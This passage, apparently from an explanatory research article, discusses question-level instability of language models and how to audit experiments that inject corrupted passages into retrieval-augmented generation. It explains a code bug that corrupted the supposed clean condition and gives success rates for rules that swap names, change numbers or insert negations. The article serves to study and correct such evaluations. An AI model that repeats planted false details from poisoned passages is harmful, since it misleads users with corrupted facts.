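| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its accuracy on the worst tenth of questions fell by almost 20 points. Asking it to reason step by step reduced that drop to 6.4 points. The affected questions differed from model to model, so developers can't identify them in advance from the questions alone.

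Training can raise both accuracy and instability. On the related test MMLU, the fully trained Qwen3.5-9B scored 73.8 percent, compared with 72.5 for its base version, but its drop in the worst tenth was 21.3 points, compared with 13.7 for the base. This was general-purpose training, so the result doesn't show that training on noisy passages causes the same problem.

Singh found similar changes between models. In 145 cases, a compressed model's test score exactly matched the original's, but in 128 of them the two models got different questions right.

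A study of noisy training should therefore give the noisy-trained and clean-trained models the same gold passages and count how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Two clean-trained models with different seeds will also disagree on some questions, so researchers need to count those disagreements for comparison.

### Did the noise reach the right passages?

Counting changes in each direction can also expose a faulty experiment. The September 2026 version of *In RAG We Trust?* traces the corrupted passage in its earlier clean condition to one line of code. For $k$ passages and a requested corruption share $p$, the program altered

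$$
\max(1, \lfloor kp \rfloor)
$$

passages, which is never zero. In the condition that was supposed to have no corruption, 14 answers changed from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right. Random variation would have produced a more even split. In the corrected experiment, the program first checked that the two prompts were identical, and only one answer out of 147 changed from right to wrong or back.

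More often, a rule altered fewer passages than requested, because many passages contained no suitable name or number to change. The table shows how often each rule altered as many passages as requested.

| Rule | One passage | Two passages | Three passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a name | 52% | 40% | 29% |
| Change a number | 41% | 18% | 6% |
| Insert a negation | 57% | 44% | 37% |

The paper withdraws its earlier ranking of the three rules because they had not delivered equal amounts of corruption.

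This experiment involved no training and only 37 distinct questions, but the same faults could make noisy training look harmless by shrinking the measured difference between the noise-trained model and the baseline. If a recipe specifies a changed number in half the examples but the edit works only 41 percent of the time, only about 20 percent of the examples are actually noisy. If false passages get into the clean training set, the baseline becomes a second noise-trained model.

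Schumacher and colleagues don't report how many passages contained a date to replace, but many of the edits must have worked, because they lowered the clean-trained models' scores. Tu and colleagues don't describe any check that their rewriting replaced the correct answer with the wrong one.

Researchers can automate these checks by recording every edit, searching the altered passages for both answers, and grouping results by the number of edits made instead of the number requested. They should also record which wrong answers the model gives. The audit's figures for spoiled answers, 35.7 to 72.0 percent, include refusals. The model repeated a planted detail in only 10.8 percent of runs with one corrupted passage, 23.5 percent with two, and 15.2 percent with three.
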